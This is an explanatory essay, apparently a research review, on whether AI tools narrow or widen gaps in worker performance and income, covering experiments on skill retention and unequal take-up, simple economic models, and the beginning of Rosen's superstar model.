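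The study also tested whether guidance could make up for a lack of skill. Some beginners with ChatGPT received a map of the topics and a suggested study order. They averaged 45 per cent, against 38 per cent for beginners with ChatGPT alone, and their scores were less spread out. The map appeared to help the least skilled users most, but the evidence for both effects was weak. Requiring an extra hour of study a day made no difference.

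People also gain more from AI if they know when they need help. Marginal Revolution's *Who benefits from working with AI?* (2024) quotes the summary of an experiment by Andrew Caplin, David Deming and colleagues in which AI helped people with low ability most, but among people of equal ability, those who judged their own ability accurately gained more. The researchers estimate that AI would reduce inequality in performance nearly twice as much if everyone's self-assessment were accurate. One likely reason is that weak performers who overrate themselves reject advice that is better than their own answers. In their review of experiments, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also conclude that people gain more from AI when they assess themselves accurately and when they are familiar with the project.

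Studies of software developers conflict on whether more experienced people gain more from AI. The three field experiments by Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers. But Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 developers by Daniotti and colleagues, in which experienced developers got most of the gains and early-career developers gained little. Imas cites an internal evaluation at Google in which experienced developers also gained more. He thinks this is because checking AI-written code and fitting it into a larger program requires judgement that comes with experience. A beginner may write a small program much faster with AI but still be unable to tell whether the code will cause problems elsewhere.

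### How a gap can shrink and then grow

In Benzell and Myers's model, the same AI can narrow or widen a gap. A job consists of several tasks, and at each task a worker has skill *L* and the AI has skill *A*. Workers hand over a task when the AI is better at it and otherwise do it themselves, so each task is done at the higher of the two skill levels, max(*L*, *A*). A formula then combines the tasks into the worker's output.

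For example, suppose a consultant's job consists of analysis and persuasion, and output is the level of analysis multiplied by the level of persuasion. Each skill is then worth more to someone who also has the other, since good analysis achieves little if the client ignores it. The weaker consultant is at level 2 in both skills, and the stronger is at level 6 in both. The AI can do only analysis.

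| AI's level at analysis | Weaker consultant's output | Stronger consultant's output | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 36 | 32 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 36 | 28 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 12 | 36 | 24 | 3 |
| 8 | 16 | 48 | 32 | 3 |
| 12 | 24 | 72 | 48 | 3 |

When the AI's level *A* is between 2 and 6, only the weaker consultant uses it. The weaker consultant produces 2*A* and the stronger still produces 36, so the gap of 36 − 2*A* shrinks as the AI improves. Above level 6, both consultants use the AI and their analysis is equally good. The stronger then produces 6*A* and the weaker 2*A*, so the gap of 4*A* grows as the AI improves. At level 12, the gap is 50% larger than it was without AI.

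The ratio, by contrast, falls from 9 to 3 and then stays there, because 3 is the ratio of the consultants' skills at persuasion, the task the AI cannot do.

An economist who ran an experiment when the AI was at level 4 would find that it helped the weaker consultant most. The finding would be correct, but it would be a poor guide to level 12. In the abstract of their 2026 revision, Benzell and Myers report that in many of the cases they study the gap falls and then rises as the technology improves. (Their formula takes the square root of the product. This makes the numbers smaller, but the gap still starts to grow at level 6.)

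If the AI had a level of 6 at both analysis and persuasion, both consultants would produce 36 and the gap would vanish. An AI with a level of 12 at analysis alone would leave a gap of 48. Benzell and Myers conclude that balanced progress across tasks is the quickest route to equal output, and that differences will remain as long as there is any part of the job the AI cannot do.

### Workers with different strengths

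In that example the stronger consultant is better at everything, but colleagues often have different strengths. Suppose output is now the sum of the two levels, so strength at one task can make up for weakness at the other. A salesperson has a level of 2 at analysis and 6 at persuasion, while an analyst has 6 at analysis and 3 at persuasion. Without AI, the analyst's output is 9 and the salesperson's is 8.

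An AI with a level of 4 at analysis raises the salesperson's output to 10 and doesn't change the analyst's. The gap is still one unit, but the salesperson is now ahead. At level 6 the salesperson leads by 12 to 9, so the gap has grown from 1 unit to 3. Economists who sorted the two by their earlier output would find that the weaker worker gained 4 units and the stronger gained none, and might wrongly report that AI had narrowed the gap. This is why Benzell and Myers stress the need to follow individual workers over time.

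The result also depends on which task the AI can do. If it had a level of 6 at persuasion instead of analysis, the analyst's output would rise from 9 to 12 and the salesperson's would stay at 8, so only the worker who was already ahead would gain.

This pair differs from the first two consultants in the correlation between skills, meaning how far people who are good at one task tend to be good at another. Benzell and Myers looked at 1,618 American workers who had taken the SAT, a university entrance test, and found a correlation of 0.61 between their mathematical and verbal scores. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation was positive in every industry and occupation. In other research they review, the correlation between social and manual skills is between −0.4 and −0.6, so people who are good at one tend to be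 worse at the other.

The model predicts that AI will narrow the gap when skills go together and the AI is better than the weakest workers but not the best. Benzell and Myers think this describes most of the office work economists have studied so far, which would explain why seven of the ten experiments found narrowing.

A single firm may not resemble the wider population, though. Suppose a firm pays enough to attract people who produce about 9 units, but not people who produce more. Applicants who are excellent at both tasks get better offers elsewhere, and the firm rejects applicants who are poor at both. Most of its staff will then be good at one task and weaker at the other, even if the two skills are positively correlated in the population. Benzell and Myers prove that the correlation inside firms is always negative if workers sort perfectly by output and the firm's total output is its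 workers' individual outputs multiplied together. Real firms sort people less neatly, but an experiment inside one could still give a different answer from the same experiment on the general public.

The model fits the debates fairly well. ChatGPT could probably find arguments on an unfamiliar topic faster than even a good student with 15 minutes to prepare, but it could not speak or respond to an opponent. If all the students with ChatGPT had similar arguments available, differences in their performance would depend more on delivery and rebuttal.

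In the model, workers always know whether the AI is better than they are and use it only when it is, so having one can never hurt them. This doesn't fit Kenya, where the weaker owners evidently did not know whether the AI was better. Benzell and Myers acknowledge this problem, and say they also leave out differences in skill at using AI.

The general progress of AI also can't explain why some gaps narrowed while others widened. The debaters used an early ChatGPT in the same year that the consultants in Boston Consulting Group's experiment used the more capable GPT-4, yet the gap widened among the debaters. The type of task seems to have mattered more. A good test of the model would be to repeat the same task with similar workers and steadily better AI, and see whether the gap changes direction where the model predicts.

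### Prediction and judgement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, explain the mixed results by distinguishing prediction, which is working out how likely different outcomes are, from judgement, which is deciding how much each outcome matters. When workers differ mainly in how well they predict, AI can make the predictions for all of them, and the weaker ones gain most. But AI's predictions are more useful to people with good judgement, so the gap widens when workers differ mainly in judgement.

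Agrawal and colleagues treat call centres as an example of the first situation and debating as an example of the second. They report that AI made the stronger debaters 12 per cent more likely to win, but Roldán-Monés's figure refers to points. The article originally also cited Aidan Toner-Rodgers's study of materials scientists, which MIT has disowned.

A small example shows how better predictions can reward judgement. Two shop owners are each deciding whether to order extra stock. They will make $100 if it sells and lose $300 if it does not, so if *p* is the chance of selling it, they should order only when

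100*p* > 300(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 75 per cent. One owner understands this. The other underestimates the loss, thinking it would be only $100, and so orders whenever the chance is better than even.

Without AI, both guess that the chance is 45 per cent every week, so neither orders and they do equally well. Then both get accurate forecasts from an AI. In a week with a 90 per cent chance, both order and can each expect to make $60. In a week with a 70 per cent chance, only the owner with poor judgement orders, and can expect to lose $20. Over the two weeks, the better judge can expect to make $60 and the other $40. Both gain from the AI, but it opens a gap between them, because the second owner's poor judgement did no harm until the forecasts were good enough to act on.

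The distinction between prediction and judgement is harder to apply to real work. Koning calls recognising the two good pieces of advice out of ten judgement, but it is mostly prediction by Agrawal and colleagues' definition, because business owners generally agree that more profit is better and disagree about which changes will bring it. A debater working out whether a piece of evidence is genuine is also mostly making a prediction.

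This affects how long strong performers are likely to keep their advantage. If the advantage comes from making predictions that AI made badly in 2023, better AI could remove it. An AI that could reliably pick out the two good pieces of advice from ten would help the weaker Kenyan owners most, because the stronger ones could already do it. In Benzell and Myers's model, choosing advice would then be another task to hand over to AI.

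If the advantage is knowing which outcomes to aim for, better AI would make it more valuable. Persuasion also becomes more valuable in the example of the two consultants, where one extra level of persuasion adds 6 units to the stronger consultant's output without AI and 12 units when the AI's analysis reaches level 12.

Differences in how much freedom jobs allow could also explain the mixed results. Ben Weidmann, who worked with Caplin and Deming on the self-assessment experiment, told Charter that he expects AI to favour skilled decision-makers in jobs that offer many choices about how to spend the day. A support worker answering the next customer has few such choices, while a business owner has many. Weidmann presents this as a hypothesis, and it would explain both results without a sharp distinction between prediction and judgement.

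## Does the gain last when the AI is taken away?

Nearly all the results so far come from people who were using the tool, so they show little about the skill gap. A support worker who has only passed on an assistant's suggestions loses the gain when the assistant is taken away. That worker depends on the firm that pays for the assistant and the company that supplies it, while one who has learned from the suggestions can take the skill to another employer.

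Researchers have found that the gain sometimes lasts and sometimes doesn't. People seem to keep more of it when they use AI to understand the work than when they use it to get the work done, though most of the evidence comes from people who chose how to use the AI.

### Support workers during outages

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could study whether the gain lasts without the AI because the support firm's assistant sometimes broke down for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, an engineer crashed it during a test, and for a while almost no chats had suggestions.

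The researchers estimated how much faster workers were during outages, when they saw no suggestions, than before they first had the assistant. Workers were hardly faster after a month of using it, but clearly faster after three months. The improvement came from workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, while those who had often ignored them showed none. *The Economics of Generative AI*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, concludes that the assistant helped workers learn and did not deskill them.

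The estimates are rough because outages were rare. They also imply that chat times fell by 15 to 25 per cent during outages but only 10 to 15 per cent when the assistant was working. Learning is unlikely to explain that difference, so the chats during outages were probably easier or different in some other way. But easier chats alone would not explain why the benefit grew with months of use. Chat length also doesn't show whether the worker solved the problem.

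The job made it easy to learn from the assistant. Before workers had it, their coaching consisted of brief weekly sessions in which managers often just pointed out a poor performance figure. The assistant suggested specific wording, and workers saw at once how the customer reacted.

### The follow-up in Argentina

Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away as soon as participants had sent their reply to the boss. Participants then explained the root cause of the problem again and answered two multiple-choice questions. In this follow-up, the more educated scored 0.300 standard deviations higher than the less educated among people who had worked without AI, and 0.200 higher among those who had been given the assistant. The assistant had closed three quarters of the education gap on the original task but only about a third in the follow-up, and the follow-up reduction could easily be due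 to chance.

How people had worked made a larger difference. Among participants who had asked for help with most of the task, the time they spent had made no difference to their replies, but it did make a difference to their follow-up scores. Those who had taken longer scored 0.732 standard deviations above people who had neither taken long nor asked for much help, while those who had worked quickly scored only 0.065 above that group.

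People who spent a long time on the task with little AI help also did well in the follow-up, so the effort may have mattered more than the help. More conscientious people may also have both worked longer and remembered more. Cruces and colleagues avoid calling this learning, because the follow-up came straight after the task and covered the same business problem.

### Developers learning a new library

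In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning more directly. They recruited 52 developers who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that keeps counting while other functions run. All could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

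Developers with the assistant averaged about 50 per cent on the quiz, and those without it about 65 per cent. (The paper reports this as a 17 per cent difference, but 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is about 15 percentage points.) The assistant did not make people reliably faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to it.

The scores differed most on debugging (finding and explaining errors in code). The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the typical developer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing those errors themselves.

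They also watched recordings of the developers with AI and sorted nearly all of them into six patterns of use.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
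| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the groups that scored below 40 per cent averaged 33 per cent. The other twelve averaged 69 per cent, slightly more than the developers who had no AI. People who handed over all the code finished fastest, while those who kept asking the assistant to fix their errors learned least and took longest. The two highest scorers also let the assistant write their code. The main difference between them and the people who only delegated was the questions they asked afterwards.

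These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so developers who were already struggling may have needed more help with errors. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, says in its account of the study that the patterns do not establish cause and effect. The comparison between developers with and without AI is more reliable because the researchers assigned the assistant at random. But they paid everyone a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to stop and learn.

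### Students with and without AI

Students learned more with AI in an experiment that gave them a fixed amount of time and rewarded them for doing well. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. All of them then took a test without AI. Students who had been free to use AI while studying and writing scored 63.5 per cent, compared with 56.3 per cent for the others. A week later they scored 53.9 per cent, compared with 50.0, though this difference is less certain.

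AI users spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. Those who mainly had AI write for them handed in much better essays than students without AI, but had no advantage a week later when everyone wrote alone. Only seven students used AI purely in this way, so this result is weak.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a loss instead. In the better controlled of their two trials on fractions, 585 adults worked through 11 problems with or without GPT-5, which already had the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 71 per cent of these, and the others solved 77 per cent. Within the AI group, people who had mostly asked for answers solved 65 per cent and those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, although the two had started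 out about equal.

A few minutes with a chatbot is very unlikely to make an adult forget fractions. Missed practice probably explains some of the drop, and lost motivation may explain more. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, and those who had mostly asked the AI for answers skipped 13 per cent of the final problems, compared with 7 per cent among those who never had AI.

The tool's design can also affect how well people perform without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in Turkish high schools by Bastani and colleagues, in which an ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48 per cent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 per cent. A version that gave hints instead of answers caused no detectable loss. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors raised scores on the GRE, an entrance exam for postgraduate study,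 by five to seven percentage points compared with no tutoring, about as much as human tutors did.

It is less clear whether stronger students learn more from AI. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 318 university students. Those from higher-ranked universities or with more prior knowledge questioned the AI's answers more, and tended to gain more from it. But on the programming assignment, the link between university ranking and the gain could have been due to chance.

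Timing may matter too. In *Who Benefits, and When?* (2026), stronger students moved on to harder problems early, while weaker students improved later, after they had learned the basics. A short study could therefore make a delay look like a lasting gap. In University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, by contrast, some law students who began with stronger analyses made them worse by accepting the AI's revisions.

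### A smaller gap in output and a larger one in skill

A trial with patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues suggests that AI can narrow the gap in output while widening the gap in skill. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* in the AEA RCT Registry, describes junior and expert lawyers drafting and criticising patent texts with and without AI, then doing so again three months later. According to The Signal, a daily newsletter on AI, the 133 lawyers did better work with AI, and the juniors gained most. When they later worked without it, senior lawyers who had been using AI did 0.45 standard deviations better than seniors who had not. Among juniors, AI produced more good results but also more poor ones. Contractor and Reyes, who cite the same trial, say the juniors' unaided work did not improve.

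The formula for a fixed task shows how this can happen. Suppose two workers, one stronger than the other, each use an AI of quality 80 to do three quarters of their work and do the rest themselves. Over a year, the stronger worker learns from the AI's work and improves by 8 points, while the weaker one learns nothing.

| | Weaker worker | Stronger worker | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, at the start | 40 | 60 | 20 |
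| With AI, at the start | 70 | 75 | 5 |
| With AI, a year later | 70 | 77 | 7 |
| Alone, a year later | 40 | 68 | 28 |

An employer who sees only the finished work sees a gap of 7 points, down from 20. But the gap between the two people working alone has grown to 28. The ratio between them falls from 1.5 to 1.1 with AI, but rises to 1.7 without it. Only a quarter of any difference in skill shows in the finished work, so the more the AI does, the less the employer can learn about the person from that work.

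*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces, makes a similar point about programmers. Two people can produce the same work with AI while only one of them is building skill, and the study's results suggest that contests held without AI make it easier to tell which one.

If the AI disappeared, the weaker worker would lose 30 points and the stronger one 9. A price rise would also affect them differently. If each point is worth a dollar, the weaker worker would pay up to $30 for the AI and the stronger up to $9. At a price of $20, the stronger worker would stop using it and produce $68 worth of output without it. The weaker worker would keep paying and have $50 left after the fee, so two thirds of the AI's benefit to that worker would go to the supplier. Competition between suppliers would hold the price down if users could switch easily.

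Italy briefly banned ChatGPT in April 2023, but the evidence from the ban is hard to interpret. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues summarise the study as finding that less experienced developers produced more and better work during the ban, but Cruces and colleagues cite it as evidence that the ban widened the gap in favour of experienced developers. ChatGPT was also only about five months old, so few people had had time to become dependent on it.

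### When the tool is always at hand

Skill without AI may matter little to someone who always has AI, at least for work that AI does reliably and that people can easily check. Few people worry about how well accountants do long division, and a test without AI measures a situation that many workers will rarely face.

It is less convincing when checking takes skill. Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell furthest behind in debugging, which developers need to find mistakes in AI-written code. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 55 students who worked with or without AI. Straight afterwards, 48 per cent of those who had used AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85 per cent of those who hadn't.

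Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 5 per cent of jobs. A skilled worker catches 80 per cent of the mistakes and an unskilled one catches 20 per cent. In 1,000 jobs, the skilled worker lets 10 mistakes through and the unskilled worker 40. If a better AI makes mistakes in only 1 per cent of jobs, those numbers fall to 2 and 8. The gap shrinks from 30 mistakes to 6, but the unskilled worker still lets through four times as many. Better AI therefore makes unaided skill matter less where mistakes do little harm, but a single missed mistake can still do serious harm in medicine or in the oversight of AI systems.

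Outages are the other exception. The support firm's outages lasted a few hours at most, and workers who had used the assistant for only a month kept little of its benefit during them. A longer outage would do more damage, especially if it affected all the colleagues who might otherwise have helped.

Even permanent access might not preserve the gains. *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, argues that today's gains come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before AI existed, and may fade as those experts retire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that later versions of the support firm's assistant could also get worse if the best workers, whose chats it learns from, start accepting its suggestions instead of writing their own replies. They found no sign of this, but their study followed workers for only about five months after they got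 the assistant.

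## Who uses AI when the choice is left to them?

The experiments gave people an AI tool and a task to use it on, and most of them used it, but many people in ordinary jobs don't use AI for their work. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 American adults that ran from June to August 2026. Of the 20,275 who had work, 55 per cent did not regularly use AI for it. Nine per cent estimated that AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and these workers accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

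Experiments that give everyone an AI tool estimate what it could do for them, but its effect in practice also depends on take-up, meaning whether, how often and how well people use a tool available to them. If the people with the most to gain are the least likely to use AI, a tool that narrows gaps in an experiment can widen them in the economy.

### How unequal take-up can reverse a result

Suppose AI raises output by 30 per cent for weaker workers who use it and by 10 per cent for stronger workers who use it, but only 20 per cent of weaker workers use it, compared with 80 per cent of stronger workers. The average gain is then 0.2 × 30 = 6 per cent for weaker workers and 0.8 × 10 = 8 per cent for stronger workers. If weaker workers make 10 units a day without AI and stronger workers make 20, their averages rise to 10.6 and 21.6 units.

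| | Weaker group | Stronger group | Ratio | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 10 | 20 | 2.00 | 10 |
| Everybody uses AI | 13 | 22 | 1.69 | 9 |
| 20% of the weaker and 80% of the stronger use AI | 10.6 | 21.6 | 2.04 | 11 |

The gap would narrow on both measures if everyone used AI, but unequal use widens it on both. When 80 per cent of the stronger group use AI, the ratio falls only if more than about 27 per cent of the weaker group use it, and the absolute gap falls only if more than 53 per cent do. AI also opens a gap within the weaker group, because those who use it make 13 units a day while equally able colleagues who don't still make 10.

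The example assumes that people who don't use AI would gain as much from it as those who do. Non-users would probably gain less, since people are more likely to use a tool if they expect it to help.

Weaker workers can also use AI more than stronger ones, as they did in Alibaba's support teams. But the assistant there showed workers suggestions, so they didn't have to work out what to use AI for.

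### Who saves time

In the Northeastern survey, 59 per cent of workers with a graduate degree estimated that AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 20 per cent of high-school graduates. The figures were 54 per cent for workers with household incomes of $100,000 or more and 19 per cent for those with household incomes below $50,000. Men were more likely than women to report saving time, at 38 per cent compared with 27 per cent.

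Most of the education gap in time saved seems to come from differences in how many people use AI. Among workers with a graduate degree, 74 per cent used AI for work at least once a month, compared with 30 per cent of high-school graduates. The difference was much smaller among users. About 80 per cent of users with a graduate degree saved an hour or more a week, compared with about 67 per cent of those who were high-school graduates. If high-school graduates used AI as widely as people with graduate degrees, and the share of users saving time stayed the same, 49 per cent of high-school graduates would save at least an hour a week. The gap would fall from 39 percentage points to about 10.

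That calculation is optimistic, because many of the people who don't use AI have jobs where AI helps less. In information and technology, 74 per cent of workers saved at least an hour a week, compared with 26 per cent in health care and social assistance and 20 per cent in hospitality and service work. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 1,533 adults in the American workforce, found that 54 per cent of white-collar workers used AI at work at least monthly, compared with 21 per cent of blue-collar workers.

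Two thirds of workers did not report saving an hour or more, so the hours saved would look concentrated even if the other third all saved the same amount. But savings were also uneven within that third. About a quarter of those workers saved eight or more hours, and they accounted for over half of the hours saved.

Workers estimated all of these savings themselves, by guessing how long their work would have taken without AI. Enthusiasts may overestimate their savings, and they are probably also heavy users, so the survey could exaggerate how concentrated the savings are. The respondents came from online panels, not a random sample of the population, although Lazer and colleagues weighted the answers to match the population on education, age and several other characteristics.

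Workers don't necessarily get to keep the time AI saves them, either. In workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66 per cent of workers said their employer had expected more of them since it became available, compared with 25 per cent where only a few people used it.

Other surveys support the pattern of use, though not the number of hours. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) cites US Census data in which 77 per cent of adults in households earning $150,000 or more had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 42 per cent in households earning under $25,000. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, October 2026) reports a study by Gallup and two partners in which 28 per cent of American employees used AI at least weekly and 54 per cent had not used it at work.

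In Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), 52 per cent of employees who used AI at least weekly had what Gallup calls a quality job, compared with 32 per cent of those who never used it. Gallup's criteria include fair pay, chances to develop and a say in decisions. The difference doesn't show that AI made the jobs better, because employers who offer good pay and training may also be more likely to provide AI. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, describes users as more likely to hold quality jobs already.

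### People who were already ahead

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) had tax records and employment histories for 18,000 Danish workers, so they could distinguish high earners taking up AI from AI users becoming high earners, which a single survey cannot do. According to Imas's summary of the study, people who used ChatGPT were already earning more than non-users before it existed. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to use it for work.

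Unlike higher earnings, experience lowered the chance of using ChatGPT, by 0.6 percentage points for each additional year, so someone with 20 more years in work would be about 12 points less likely to use it. Novices also gain most in many of the experiments, so their greater use should help them catch up with experienced colleagues. ChatGPT could therefore widen the gap between high and low earners while narrowing the one between novices and veterans. In the Northeastern survey, though, 25 per cent of workers aged 18 to 24 saved time, compared with 39 per cent of those aged 25 to 44.

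Take-up can be low even when the employer pays and the tool suits the job. Fiona Chen and James Stratton (2026) studied about 100,000 engineers at 500 firms, using differences in when the firms bought licences for the coding assistants GitHub Copilot or Cursor. Eighteen months after a firm bought the tools, only about half of its engineers had started using them.

The tools still raised coding activity by 8.5 per cent, and engineers finished tasks 8.7 per cent faster with no measurable loss of quality. The estimated effects were slightly larger for senior engineers, but this could be chance. Firms that sell software produced more of it as a result, while firms that use software internally, such as a retailer with a website to maintain, did not.

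### Differences between countries

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people use its Claude models. In September 2025, the company compared each country's use with the level expected from its working-age population. Use was 4.6 times the expected level in Singapore and 2.9 times in Canada, but only 0.27 times in India and 0.2 times in Nigeria. On average, a working-age person in Singapore used Claude about 17 times as much as one in India. Because India has so many people, Anthropic estimates that it still accounted for 5.8 per cent of Claude.ai use in November 2025, second only to the United States.

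The latest edition with country figures shows a slightly larger gap between countries. The top 20 accounted for 48 per cent of population-adjusted use by February 2026, up from 45 per cent (Anthropic, 2026). The gap shrank within the United States, where the share of the five states with the highest use per person fell from 30 per cent in August 2025 to 24 per cent six months later. At that pace, the states would reach roughly equal use per person in five to nine years, longer than Anthropic's previous estimate of two to five.

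Claude is only one of several popular AI systems. If people in a country switched from Claude to a cheaper rival, these figures would fall even though the country was using as much AI as before.

### Why people hold back

Price is a serious obstacle in poor countries. Imas cites a calculation that ChatGPT Pro, one of OpenAI's premium subscriptions, would cost 38.6 months of income in low-income countries (presumably for a year). ChatGPT also has free versions, so price probably affects which models people can use, and how heavily, more than whether they use AI at all. In rich countries, price explains less about who uses AI. The engineers Chen and Stratton studied had employers who paid for the tools, but many still did not use them.

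Some employers restrict AI. Many of the Danish workers reported that their employer's rules or a lack of training kept them from using ChatGPT.

Training seems to help. In the Northeastern survey, 83 per cent of AI users with formal training from their employer saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67 per cent of users without it. But this comparison leaves out everyone who doesn't use AI, so it cannot show whether training leads people to start using it. Employers may also train the staff whose work suits AI best. In Google research cited by Bailey, which bears more directly on take-up, a single training session tripled daily AI use among women in the United Kingdom. But Google sells AI products, and Bailey doesn't give the starting level, so the rise could be only a few percentage points.

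People also need time to practise. When Microsoft introduced its Copilot assistant in one of its own divisions, use jumped at first and then collapsed because employees had no time set aside to experiment. According to Imas, use recovered only after the company changed how it managed the rollout.

Managers' support is closely linked to use. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) analysed Gallup surveys that followed more than 30,000 American employees from 2023 to early 2026. After adjusting for demographic differences and workplace practices, he found that those who thought their employer had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week. Only 26 per cent of workers strongly agreed that their employer had communicated such a strategy.

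Makridis thinks employees judge whether their firm has a clear AI strategy more by how their managers behave than by official policy, because those who got helpful feedback and trusted their leaders were more likely to see one. But using AI could be a cause of seeing a strategy rather than a result of it, since someone who uses AI every day is more likely to notice that the firm has a plan for it. Firms with more to gain from AI are also more likely to write a plan.

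A study of ordinary workplace training at a car manufacturer, a restaurant chain and a retailer provides better evidence that managers matter (Diaz and colleagues, 2025). As Imas reports, when a manager whose teams did a lot of training replaced one whose teams did little, participation rose sharply within weeks. The team's enthusiasm is unlikely to have changed so quickly. It is a reasonable guess that managers have the same influence over the use of AI, but this study did not test it.

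Support for using AI tends to go to people who already have an advantage. In a Boston Consulting Group survey that Imas cites, managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers, and only 25 per cent of front-line workers had their leaders' support.

Some people avoid AI because they consider it cheating. Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024), as summarised by Imas, studied 595 business students in Norway. Men were 25 per cent more likely than women to be heavy users, and the gap was widest for the women with the best results. Women were more likely to consider AI use cheating and to give up if the tool failed the first time. The gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for these attitudes, though using AI rarely may also lead people to think less well of it. Unlike in the example of the two groups, some of the strongest students used AI less.

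Women who do use AI may also hand over less of their work. Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage records. The share of sessions in which users handed Claude a task with little further input was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men in similar occupations. Women made up only 12 per cent of the sample, which does not represent the general population. Handing over less work could protect women's skills but also save them less time.

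### Catch-up and lock-in

Imas and his co-author describe two paths AI adoption could take. In the first, catch-up, AI becomes cheaper and easier to use, employers provide training, and use spreads to the people who gain most from it in experiments. The narrowing of gaps that researchers have found in controlled trials would then appear in the wider economy. In the second, lock-in, use remains concentrated among people who are already ahead, who turn their early start into a growing advantage through practice, contacts and better ways of organising their work.

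Makridis's data might seem to support lock-in. By early 2026, nearly 46 per cent of people earning at least $180,000 used AI several times a week, compared with about 19 per cent of those earning under $48,000, and the gap had been growing. Since 2024, most of the growth in frequent use had come from occasional users using AI more often, rather than from new users.

But gaps in take-up also grow for a while even when the group behind eventually catches up, as would happen if low earners followed exactly the same path as high earners, five years later.

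| | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners who use AI | 10% | 50% | 90% | 98% |
| Low earners who use AI | 2% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Gap in percentage points | 8 | 40 | 40 | 8 |

The gap grows from 8 points to 40 in the first five years, so someone who saw only those years might conclude that low earners would stay behind. But as long as even the leading groups include many non-users, a growing gap between income groups or countries doesn't show whether those behind will eventually catch up.

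Lock-in requires early users to keep some advantage after others have started. Anthropic's March report contains some evidence of such an advantage. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same tasks, and about 4 when it also adjusted for factors such as the model and the country. The earlier users may have improved with practice, or those who got poor results may have stopped using Claude. The success rates also rely on Claude's own judgment of whether a conversation had succeeded.

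Even if practice explains the advantage, newcomers can get the same six months of practice. The advantage would last only if people kept improving for years, or if early users turned it into something that others couldn't easily copy, such as a promotion or loyal customers. Better AI could also make some of their practice obsolete, for example if newer models no longer needed carefully worded instructions.

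There are also some signs of catch-up, such as the shrinking gap between American states. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the average wage for the kinds of task people brought to Claude.ai fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90. This was partly because more people were asking simple questions about things like sport and the weather, so the drop is weak evidence that AI has spread to lower-paid jobs.

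To catch up, people also need to use AI for enough of their work. If every worker used it at least once a month, take-up would be equal by the broadest measure, but someone who saved eight hours a week would still be far ahead of someone who saved one. Heavier use also costs more. In the June data, a typical work conversation about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as one about tasks from the worst-paid third. Falling prices would make heavy use affordable for more people, but they would help less if the strongest agents remained expensive.

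## How can small differences in ability become large differences in income?

Even if everyone used AI equally well, some people could earn far more from it than others. Pay depends on skill, but also on how many buyers a person can serve and who else could serve those buyers. In some markets, people who are only slightly better than their competitors earn many times as much. Economists call this the superstar effect.

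### Rosen's model

The American economist Sherwin Rosen explained the effect in a 1981 article, *The Economics of Superstars*, using a model that rests on two conditions. First, buyers do not treat two mediocre services as equal to one good one. Someone who needs a heart operation would not swap one excellent surgeon for two poor ones. Second, one seller can serve many buyers at little extra cost. A comedian does much the same work for an audience of 50 or 500, and television can raise the audience to millions.

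Under these conditions income rises faster than talent, and a simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose a seller of quality *q* can charge each buyer *vq*, where *v* is the going price for a unit of quality. Serving *m* buyers costs the seller *c* × *m*ᵇ, where *b* is greater than 1, so each extra buyer costs a little more to serve than the last. The seller's income is

*vqm* − *c* × *m*ᵇ.

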